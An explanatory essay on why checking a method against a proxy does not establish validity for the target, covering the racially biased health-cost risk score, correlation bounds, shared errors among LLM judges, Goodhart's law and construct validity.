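# The Proxy Problem in Evaluation: Why Validity for a Correlate Is Not Validity for the Target

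## What a proxy is and what it means to evaluate against one

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of another quantity they care about more, because they expect the two to be related. Hospital managers count readmissions to judge the quality of care. Cancer researchers track tumour growth when they want to know how long patients will live. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their records show only whether the police arrested that person again. People then use the proxy to judge something else, such as a drug or a risk score. Even if a risk score predicts arrests very well, someone still has to show that it predicts crime.

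In an evaluation against a proxy, the method, M, is the test, model, score or treatment being evaluated. The proxy, P, is what the evaluator can observe, and the target, T, is what the evaluator wants to know about. The evaluator compares M with P and then draws a conclusion about M and T. That conclusion needs a further premise about how P relates to T, which the comparison can't establish because it doesn't include T.

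Proxy validity is a method's demonstrated success at tracking or moving the proxy, and target validity is its success at tracking or moving the target. Neither term is standard, and each field has its own name for the gap between them. Psychologists who check hiring tests against supervisors' ratings call it the criterion problem, where the criterion is the measure they check a test against. Statisticians who work on clinical trials speak of validating a surrogate. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write of a "proxy-construct mismatch", where a construct is an attribute that can't be observed directly, such as academic success.

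*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) locates the gap between proxy and target by splitting the building of a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose a recorded quantity to represent the target. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that quantity. They can check the prediction step by testing the model on data held back from training, but they cannot check the measurement step this way because the data do not include the target. Strong performance on held-back data therefore does not establish that the predictions are valid for the target.

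The same paper recommends the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, which involves supposing that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and considering which worries would remain. Most of them will concern the link between P and T, and making the model more accurate cannot remove those. In hiring, for example, employers want to know who would do well in a job, but developers often use past hiring decisions as the proxy. If past managers marked women down, software that reproduces their decisions perfectly will do the same and still be scored as accurate. Coston (2026) warns in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that standard evaluations can approve an algorithm in this way.

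### Why evaluators settle for proxies

Evaluators mostly use proxies because they can't observe the target, or because observing it would be expensive. Some targets arrive too late to be useful. A school that wants to help struggling students can't wait to see who graduates. Others are too rare to observe reliably. A fatal side effect that strikes one patient in fifty thousand will probably not appear in a trial of three thousand. A full assessment of every patient's health needs is possible in principle, but few health systems would pay for it. Sometimes observing the target would be wrong. A child welfare agency would have to stay away from children it believed to be in danger to learn how they would fare without its help.

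Some targets cannot be observed directly. Welfare fraud, for example, depends on what the claimant intended. Coston recounts that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, which grouped honest mistakes with fraud.

Liu and colleagues distinguish targets that are fundamentally unobservable from those missing from the data for practical reasons. If a target is only expensive to measure, an evaluator can observe it in a small sample of cases and compare the proxy with it there. True criminal behaviour leaves no complete record, so the evaluator has to rely on assumptions and indirect evidence.

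### Repeatable and still wrong

People usually defend a proxy by saying that it correlates with the target. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation across a group. At 1 they rise and fall exactly in step, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls exactly in step as the other rises. Height and weight correlate positively among adults, though many short people outweigh tall ones. Because a correlation summarises the whole group, we cannot tell from it why the quantities move together, or whether they do so equally in every part of the group.

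Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree with each other, whatever they measure. Validity concerns whether they measure the intended thing. Medical spending can be measured very reliably without being a valid measure of medical need. Two clerks who add up the same patient's insurance claims for the same year should reach the same total, but that total also depends on whether the patient could get time off work to see a doctor. Repeating the addition would not reveal this dependence.

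A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Write the proxy as

P = T + S + E

where E is random noise that changes from one measurement to the next, and S is a systematic part that stays the same every time and has nothing to do with the target. Suppose the three parts are independent of each other. Reliability is then the share of the variance of P (its spread across people) that comes from T and S together. If E is zero, reliability is a perfect 1. But if S varies as much as T does, the correlation between P and T is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the variance of S is three times that of T, the correlation falls to 0.5, and reliability is still 1. Averaging many measurements shrinks E and leaves S untouched.

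High reliability is therefore not evidence that S is small. A correlation of 0.71 between P and T also does not guarantee that a method that tracks P also tracks T, since the method may be tracking S. The proof is in the next section.

### Labels and effects

Evaluators use proxies in two ways that need different evidence. They can use a proxy to label individual cases, such as whether a patient is high-need or a scan shows cancer. This requires evidence that the proxy sorts cases as the target would. They can also use a proxy to measure the effect of an intervention, which requires evidence of whether and how much the target changes when a treatment changes the proxy.

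The same quantity can be a decent label but a bad measure of effect. Sicker people tend to cost more, so spending sorts patients roughly by need. But Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling a patient in a treatment program can raise spending while improving health. Someone who judged the program by total spending might therefore rate it poorly even though it improved patients' health.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference with two parables, the first from Kleinberg and colleagues. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what effect the drug would have. No single patient's record contains that information, because the patient either took the drug or didn't.

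Institutions often treat the second kind of problem as though it were the first. They predict who is at highest risk and assume, sometimes wrongly, that those people will gain most from help. One US program scored unemployment claimants by how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to take employment and training services. Black and colleagues, whose 2003 study Liu and colleagues discuss, found that predicted time on benefits was in general unrelated to how much the services helped, so even a perfect forecast of that time would not have helped the agency choose whom to train.

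### Cost as a stand-in for health need

The best-documented case of a label that passed its check but didn't serve its purpose comes from American health care. "High-risk care management" programs give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. One of the most widely used was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

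*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm used at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict total medical spending the next year. The hospital's care program automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors for consideration. In the terms above, M is the risk score, P is next year's spending and T is health need.

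Outside researchers rarely see inside a commercial algorithm. This team had the inputs, the scores, the proxy the algorithm predicted, and the patients' later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. They could therefore check the same scores against both the proxy and the health records, which were much closer to the target.

The score predicted the proxy, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 a year and White patients' averaged $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score have about the same average outcome in each group.

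The score did badly when evaluated against health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3 percent. Black patients were also less healthy than White patients with the same score on measures of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

Both results can hold because Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Under the Oracle Test, even a perfect predictor of spending would reproduce the whole gap.

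A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. But people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness, so this error would tend to make the gap look smaller. The laboratory values provide further evidence that doesn't depend on diagnosis codes, though a patient still has to turn up for the test.

The most widely quoted estimate of what a better label would have changed is a rise in the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure comes from a simulation, not from the output of a real algorithm. The researchers swapped healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

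In a separate experiment, the team tested the label directly by training three new models that differed only in the quantity they predicted. They then tried the models on patients held back from training. The table shows what share of these patients' total costs and chronic conditions belonged to those each model placed at or above its 97th percentile, and how many of that group were Black.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
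|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did terribly on the others. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-priority group, even though it might have seemed minor to someone comparing overall accuracy.

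The choice of inputs also matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) revisits the case using the synthetic data that the original team released to protect patients' privacy. It compares two models trained to predict cost, one with 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and one with 128, all about current health. At every program size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Extra inputs generally improve prediction of the proxy, but inputs that mostly help predict spending can make the model worse at identifying who is ill.

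### What happened next

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a test on the manufacturer's data, and the researchers described wider use as a goal for a future round of development.

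UnitedHealth publicly defended the product in a statement printed by Government Technology, noting that the researchers had found the model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, and it is a claim of proxy validity. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that the score was one element among many and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

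The hospital's records count against that reply, because they show that doctors there corrected little of the error. The patients who ended up in the program were 19.2 percent Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9 percent.

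FOX 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* that New York's financial and health regulators had opened an investigation and called the results unlawful. In 2020, another vendor, Milliman, applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own Medicare models and reported no sign of bias, though it had an obvious interest in finding none.

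A federal regulation under the Affordable Care Act followed in 2024. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids the health providers it covers to discriminate by race through such tools. It also requires them to keep looking for risky tools, but in the text that CustomsMobile (2024) reproduces, this duty applies to tools with input variables that measure race or similar traits. The algorithm in the 2019 study excluded race. Read literally, the general ban would cover that algorithm, but the duty to look for risky tools might not, because the fault lay in the label. A federal court struck down the wider rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, and HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination.

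*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes checking the label itself through a "proxy audit" before deployment, in which developers and health systems ask what the predicted quantity measures, and for whom. The paper argues that an audit of this algorithm would have exposed the problem in advance. That is plausible, because insurance claims carry diagnosis codes as well as costs, so an auditor could have compared the score with both recorded illness and spending. The manufacturer found the excess of chronic conditions in its own national data after the researchers prompted it to look.

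## Why agreement with a proxy does not carry over to the target

An evaluator who has checked a method, M, against a proxy, P, knows how strongly the two correlate. Earlier research may also have established how strongly P correlates with the target, T. If both correlations are high, it is tempting to conclude that M must correlate well with T. Write a for the correlation between M and P, b for the correlation between P and T, and r(M,T) for the one the evaluator wants. Then a and b fix only a range:

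ab − √((1−a²)(1−b²)) ≤ r(M,T) ≤ ab + √((1−a²)(1−b²))

Suppose a measure M correlates with the proxy at a = 0.8 and the proxy correlates with the target T at b = 0.6, both large by the usual conventions of social science. The correlation between M and T must lie within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), which is 0.48 ± 0.48, so it could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

*When is correlation transitive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, has a short proof. Rescale all three quantities to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then split M into a part that follows P and a leftover, U, that is uncorrelated with P. Split T the same way, with leftover V:

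M = aP + √(1−a²) U

T = bP + √(1−b²) V

Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives r(M,T) = ab + √((1−a²)(1−b²)) × r(U,V). The correlation between the leftovers, r(U,V), can be anything from −1 to 1, and those two extremes give the ends of the range for r(M,T). Comparing M with P cannot narrow that range, because neither leftover is correlated with P.

If a and b are positive, r(M,T) is guaranteed to be positive only when a² + b² is greater than 1. M accounts for a share a² of P's variance, and T accounts for a share b². If these shares add up to more than 1, they must overlap. Otherwise, M and T may account for separate parts of P's variance. If a and b are equal, each must exceed 0.71 to guarantee that r(M,T) is positive, and each must reach 0.87 to guarantee that it is at least 0.5.

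Correlations that high are rare in fields such as education, as Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009) note in *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*. They cite real film data in which longer films had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.32) and newer films were longer (0.51), yet newer films had lower ratings (−0.15). A related but more dangerous problem in clinical trials is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy that correlates positively with health but harms patients.

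Castro Sotos and colleagues gave 279 students in introductory statistics courses in Madrid two of the three correlations among three variables and asked what followed about the third. Both were positive, but not high enough to guarantee that the third was too. Almost half of the students (49 percent) chose an answer in which it was certainly positive, and only 13 percent got the question completely right. Of the students who saw the problem as correlations, 64 percent made this mistake, compared with 37 percent of those who saw it as shares of variance.

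Two ways of weighting the items on a test can give highly correlated scores without predicting every criterion equally well. Some psychologists had made the same mistake in print, concluding that the predictions must be equally good, and McCornack (1956), in *A Criticism of Studies Comparing Item-Weighting Methods*, derived a formula showing that they need not be. If the scores correlate 0.95 and one set correlates 0.5 with job performance, the other could correlate with job performance anywhere from 0.20 to 0.75. Langford, Schwertman and Owens published the general range in 2001, though Freakonometrics' *Non transitivity of correlation for random vectors in dimension 3* (2012), a blog post, traces an equivalent condition to an exercise Kendall set in 1948.

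### How shared error reverses a ranking

It is easy to build a proxy on which a useless method scores well. Let

P = 0.6T + 0.8N

where T and N each have variance 1 and are unrelated. N is a systematic error, like S in the earlier formula P = T + S + E. The correlation between P and T is 0.6. The table shows four methods that someone might evaluate against this proxy. "Noise" is random error with variance 1 that is unrelated to everything else.

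| Method | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|
| N alone | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.8P + 0.6 × noise | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.96T + 0.28N | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.6T + 0.8 × noise | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Three of the methods score exactly 0.80 on the proxy, but their correlations with the target range from the lowest possible value to the highest. N alone scores well because of shared error, meaning that it tracks a part of the proxy unrelated to the target.

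An evaluator who goes by the proxy will prefer N alone to 0.6T + 0.8 × noise, because N correlates 0.80 with the proxy and the other method correlates only 0.36. But N alone is useless for learning about the target, while the other method correlates 0.60 with it.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes this worse. If all the quantities are normally distributed, an evaluator with ten cases would, by luck, rank the two methods correctly about one time in ten. With a hundred cases that would almost never happen, and the evaluator would report the wrong ranking with a tiny p-value.

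In the larger of the two cost models that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared, past spending may have acted partly like N.

### When the errors are unrelated

The picture is much better if M and P each consist of T plus errors of their own, and those errors are independent of each other given T. If the relations are also linear, then

r(M,P) = r(M,T) × r(P,T)

and dividing gives r(M,T) = r(M,P) / r(P,T). For the method 0.6T + 0.8 × noise, that is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60, which is correct. In this case checking against the proxy makes a method look worse than it is. And because the divisor is the same for every method, ranking the methods by the proxy gives the right order however weak the proxy is. The evaluator just needs more data to see the differences.

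Statisticians call this division the correction for attenuation, and it goes back to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman. Researchers rarely know r(P,T), so they often substitute the square root of P's reliability. That corrects only for random error, not for a systematic error such as N.

The formula can also reveal shared error. No correlation can exceed 1, so if the errors are independent, M can't agree with P more closely than P agrees with T. For N alone the correction gives 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33, which is impossible. Sampling error and curved relationships aside, a method that agrees with the proxy more closely than the proxy agrees with the target must share error with the proxy.

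But staying under that ceiling is only weak evidence that a method tracks the target. A method made of 0.5N plus enough noise to bring its variance to 1 has a correlation of only 0.40 with the proxy. The correction raises this to 0.67, although the method's true correlation with the target is 0. To discover this, an evaluator needs some cases in which someone has observed the target.

### Are errors usually independent in practice?

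Evaluators look at methods that people built, often from the same records as the proxy, and then keep the ones that agree with the proxy best. This weakens the objection that a method like N alone is contrived because real methods and real proxies mostly go wrong in unrelated ways. *When is correlation transitive* offers some support for that objection. If M, P and T are random directions in a high-dimensional space, apart from having correlations a and b, then r(M,T) is ab on average, which is positive whenever a and b are. But that average is over arbitrary methods, and the essay's comments concede that anyone who knows what drives the correlations can do better than the average.

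Multiple-choice exams are a convenient way to test whether language models make mistakes independently, because the answer key shows which answers are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched about 60 percent of the time on average. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

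Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models will agree on a wrong answer, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This hardly matters to an evaluator who uses one model's answers as the proxy for the truth, because a wrong answer that both models pick counts in favour of the model being graded, whatever made it tempting.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated models more accurate than itself. Grading this way can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 exam questions right. A model that copies the judge's answers gets a grade of 100, though it too has only 80 right. A better model gets 90 right, including the 80 the judge got right, and gives the judge's wrong answer on six of the other ten, so its grade is 86.

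Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the warning sign from the correction formula in AI systems that grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts. They compared three language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted grade without writing text. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. They point out that noisy human labels could produce this pattern even if the judges shared no errors, and that it could also arise if all the judges tended to grade low.

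They therefore examined the 84 cases in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident while disagreeing with the human label. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. These cases were hand-picked, and across all of Jev's errors the excess over the expected rate was smaller, about 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the dataset. On most of the confident errors that several people had graded, the graders had disagreed too, so some of Jev's "errors" may be defensible. On one dataset of learners' essays, the language models repeated a second decision model's confident errors no more often than chance would predict, so errors are sometimes independent, though it would have been hard to predict on which datasets.

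Methods and proxies can also share error because both are measured on the same people. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied this at the online retailer Zalando. Online companies test changes on random groups of customers and want to know the effect on a slow "north star" metric, such as a customer's value over many years. To choose a faster proxy, they check which metric's effects have tracked the north star's in past experiments. But if the group that gets the change happens to contain more big spenders, both metrics will look better even if the change did nothing.

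Provenzano measured how well decisions based on the chosen metrics performed on the north star metric. The standard way of choosing metrics scored 0.249 when one half of the customers was used to make the decisions and the other half to evaluate them, but appeared to score 0.562 when the same customers were used for both.

The same paper contains the best argument against worrying too much about shared error. Across 69 candidate metrics, those with more shared error also tended to be the ones that truly tracked the north star metric, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on the company's data, the standard method ranked two metrics correctly 82 percent of the time, while the most aggressive correction for shared error did so 64 percent of the time.

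Shared error can widen the gap between a good metric and a worse one. In Provenzano's example, the true values for two metrics are 1.0 and 0.8, and shared error adds 1.0 and 0.4, so the observed gap is 0.8. A perfect correction shrinks the gap to 0.2 without reducing the noise, so telling the metrics apart would take sixteen times as many experiments. But this depends on the better metric having more shared error. Clickbait works the other way. People who click more also buy more, but a change that raises clicks with misleading headlines may lower sales. In P = 0.6T + 0.8N, the shared error belongs entirely to the useless method, so it can only mislead.

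Errors in the proxy matter less for ranking when they affect every method alike. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on the efficiency of computer code, uses a labelling tool that is wrong about 16 percent of the time. This error rate does not necessarily hide a difference of a few points between two models, because both are scored against the same wrong labels and much of the error cancels in the comparison. Treating the errors as independent for each model overstated the random variation in the difference by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. The errors would cancel less if one of the models tended to make the same mistakes as the labelling tool.

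### The same proxy in another population

The value of b depends on who is in the sample, although we have treated it as fixed so far. Even if the proxy remains P = 0.6T + 0.8N, b changes with how much the target varies from person to person. That variation changes whenever a clinic sees only severe cases or an employer has data only on the people it hired.

| Spread (standard deviation) of T | Correlation of P with T | Proxy score of N alone | Proxy score of 0.6T + 0.8 × noise |
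|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| As before | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Twice as large | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The measurement process is the same in every row. When people differ less in the target, more of the variation in the proxy comes from N, so the useless method looks better. When they differ twice as much as before, the proxy puts the two methods in the right order. A sound validation study in the general population may therefore be no guide to what will happen in a specialist clinic.

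This is a practical problem for anyone who takes a and b from different papers. To help link variables from separate studies, Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out how high two of the correlations among three variables must be to guarantee a given level for the third. The guarantee applies only if both correlations hold in the same population. If M and P correlate at 0.9 among hospital patients, and P and T correlate at 0.9 among healthy volunteers, no correlation between M and T is guaranteed in either group.

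The relation between proxy and target can also change from one setting to another. Spending reflects illness differently where patients pay for each visit than where visits are free. The relation can also differ between groups in the same hospital, as it did for the Black and White patients whose costs differed at the same level of illness. Spending might then track illness well within each group but still rank patients from different groups in the wrong order.

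### How this differs from Goodhart's law

People often cite Goodhart's law here: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this saying, "target" means something people aim for, so it refers to the proxy P. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens once people pursue a proxy, but none of the problems so far required that. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 can mislead an evaluator even if nobody has ever tried to raise the proxy's value.

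*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* separates the two problems in the same way. Proxies are imperfect from the start because people create them with limited time and information. Journal editors, for example, can't know whether a study will replicate before they accept it. Competition for publications then gives researchers reasons to undermine the proxy further.

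John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the second problem, which they call proxy failure, in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when someone rewards or selects on the basis of a proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal. For example, in 1902, French officials in Hanoi who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the money.

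This can happen without cheating. Suppose a school admits applicants by P = 0.6T + 0.8N, where T is the trait it wants and N is irrelevant, again with normal distributions. Applicants who score 3 standard deviations above average on P will average 1.8 above on T and 2.4 above on N, so the school has selected more strongly for N than for T. This becomes a serious problem when good candidates are rare, as in drug discovery.

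Training on the proxy has a similar effect. Suppose a model initially tracks T perfectly and also has access to N. Its correlation with the proxy is 0.6. Training it to predict the proxy would raise that correlation to 1 but lower its correlation with the target from 1 to 0.6. The same training would improve a model with no initial information about the target, raising its correlation with the target from 0 to 0.6.

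Whether pursuing a proxy does harm depends partly on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, that compete for limited resources. Overall value is their sum, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy pushes happiness to about 4.25 and beauty to 0. This lowers overall value from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, for someone who started with 2 of each.

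Neth shows that maximising a proxy of this kind eventually makes things worse than the status quo if the proxy leaves out something so important that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. Such a proxy can still be "locally valid", meaning that raising it helps for a while. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps improving after the target has begun to decline.

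John and colleagues don't think pressure on a proxy always makes it fail. Grades can inflate while still showing which students did better, and some biological signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they signal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds a qualification from AI training, where developers reward a model according to a proxy for what they want. The usual measures of a reward's quality count every departure from the true goal as harmful, and the paper argues that this is too coarse because different errors affect training differently.

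Some commentaries on John and colleagues' article discuss why proxies are imperfect. *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between how easily people can read a proxy and how faithfully it represents the goal. A single exam grade is easy to compare across thousands of students, but a teacher's written report may describe each student better.

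Fernández-Dols (2024) rejects describing proxies as successes or failures. In this view, most proxies are "impossible translations" of vague goals into precise numbers, and people call a proxy successful when a social system is willing to keep up the illusion that it is meeting its goals. This seems too sweeping for targets such as survival, where a patient is either alive after five years or not. It is more convincing for targets such as good education. If people don't agree on what the target is, r(M,T) has no definite value, and an evaluator has to decide what the measure is supposed to mean before asking how well it works.

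## What it means to call a measure valid

The range for r(M,T) supplies the mathematical part of a longer argument:

1. To call a method valid is to claim something about how it relates to the target.
2. An evaluation against a proxy yields evidence about how the method relates to the proxy.
3. That evidence does not settle how the method relates to the target.
4. The claim of validity therefore needs separate support, from evidence that connects the target to the proxy or to the method itself.

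Few people would deny that checking M against P yields evidence about M and P, but this evidence does not determine r(M,T), as proved in the last section. People do disagree about whether validity concerns a target beyond the proxy. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1940s, largely because they test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety.

### Validity as correlation

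The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates." Four years later, the psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote that claiming a test measures "anything over and above its criterion" was "pure speculation." If they were right, the first premise of the argument above is false. A risk score that predicts spending would be valid for spending, and it would make no sense to ask whether it also measured some unobserved health need.

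This view makes more sense when compared with the older definition, that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Validity*, Bandalos (2018) gives the example of a test whose developers define extroversion as speaking in a loud voice and ask whether people complain of the noise. The test measures what its developers say it measures, but it probably won't identify good telemarketers. An employer could at least check whether scores correlate with sales. Bandalos adds that the correlation coefficient was still fairly new, and that logical positivism, which put great weight on what observation can verify, was influential at the time.

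Under Guilford's rule, a test is valid for anything it correlates with. In the 2003 dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the psychologist Denny Borsboom puts the correlation between height and weight in the general population at about 0.80, so the rule would make a bathroom scale a rather valid measure of height. But if someone gains ten kilos, the reading goes up and their height stays the same.

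Borsboom gives other examples where Guilford's rule fails. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the distance and strength of the discharge, yet a microphone doesn't measure light. The rule can also reject a valid measure. If a carpenter measures a batch of rods that are all the same length, the readings can't correlate with length, because the lengths don't vary, even though the metre stick works. And since almost everything in the social sciences correlates at least slightly with everything else, the rule makes every test somewhat valid for almost everything.

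A correlate can still be useful for forecasting. A tailor without a tape measure could guess customers' heights from their weights, and at a correlation of 0.80 the guesses would be much better than nothing. The mistake is to conclude that a correlate measures T because it helps predict T, and then to rely on it in a case where it is a poor guide to T.

### The criterion problem

If validity is correlation with a criterion, then the worth of a validity claim depends on the criterion. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, recounts that by the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists who design hiring tests had run hundreds of studies of how well tests predicted criteria, but had taken much more care over the tests than over the criteria. One of them, Robert Wherry, remarked in 1957, "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very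 carefully."

Robert L. Thorndike, who edited *Research Problems and Techniques* (1947) for the US Army Air Forces, introduced the terms *ultimate criterion* and *immediate criterion*. The ultimate criterion is everything that makes up success in a job, and nobody ever records all of it. Even for an administrative assistant, it might include typing accuracy, initiative, punctuality and getting on with clients. *Evaluating Criterion*, the textbook chapter that gives this example, describes the list as partial. An immediate criterion is something an employer can measure soon, such as a grade in a training course. In the terms used here, the ultimate criterion is T and the immediate criterion is P.

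An immediate criterion can omit part of the target, which is called *criterion deficiency*, or include something that doesn't belong to the target, which is called *criterion contamination*. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, takes these terms from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor.

Contamination is the systematic part S in the earlier formula P = T + S + E. SIOP gives an example in which knowing the test score contaminates the ratings. A supervisor hears that an employee got a top score in critical reasoning, and later rates that employee's decisions more generously. The test then predicts the ratings partly because the supervisor knew the result. Supervisors' ratings also depend on how much they like the person.

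A criterion is deficient when it leaves out part of what it is meant to represent. The psychologist John Jenkins, who helped the US Navy develop tests for choosing combat pilots during the Second World War, warned that investigators tend to accept whatever measure is convenient, even if it captures an unimportant part of the job. Examiners could score flying skill objectively, but judgement and emotional adjustment were harder to score and so were likely to be left out of the criterion. Suppose that a pilot's real performance depends equally on skill and judgement, and that the two are unrelated. A test that measures only skill, and does so perfectly, has a correlation of 1 with a skill-only criterion and 0.71 with real performance. A test that measures real performance perfectly has a correlation of only 0.71 with the skill-only criterion, so the Navy would pick the worse test if it used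 that criterion to choose between them.

Neither more data nor a more reliable criterion would help. Gottfredson points out that, given enough cases, an unreliable criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a reliable one, as long as both measure the same kind of performance. This is the case of unrelated errors described earlier. The worry is about criteria that measure a different kind of performance. For example, military psychologists often checked their selection tests against training grades, and some feared that the services were turning away people who were poor at schoolwork but would have been good at the job.

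The US military later responded by building better criteria. One project developed at least 16 types, including work samples, computer simulations and ratings by different people, but it was still unclear which to trust. Gottfredson argues that there is generally no ultimate criterion available to check them against, and that even measures designed to capture the same thing will probably capture different parts of it. Choosing among them partly means deciding which kinds of performance the organization values, so the choice can't be based on statistics alone.

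### Constructs and their networks

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, tried to explain what a tester should do when no criterion is good enough. They started from the problem that checking each criterion against a more ultimate one never ends. They still saw a use for criteria. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks, for example, needs to know only whether the scores predict good work. But saying that a test measures a construct, such as anxiety, is a larger claim and needs a different kind of evidence.

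In their main hypothetical example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict palm sweating. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it is fair to ask whether X measures academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also take the news badly.

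The psychologist then finds that X correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair their thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition theory. Together, these results support the claim about anxiety much better than a very high correlation with sweating would have.

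Cronbach and Meehl called the theory behind such predictions a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connect constructs to each other and to observable things. On their account, anxiety gets its meaning from its place in this network. A test has construct validity to the extent that its correlations match those the network predicts, including the ones that should be near zero.

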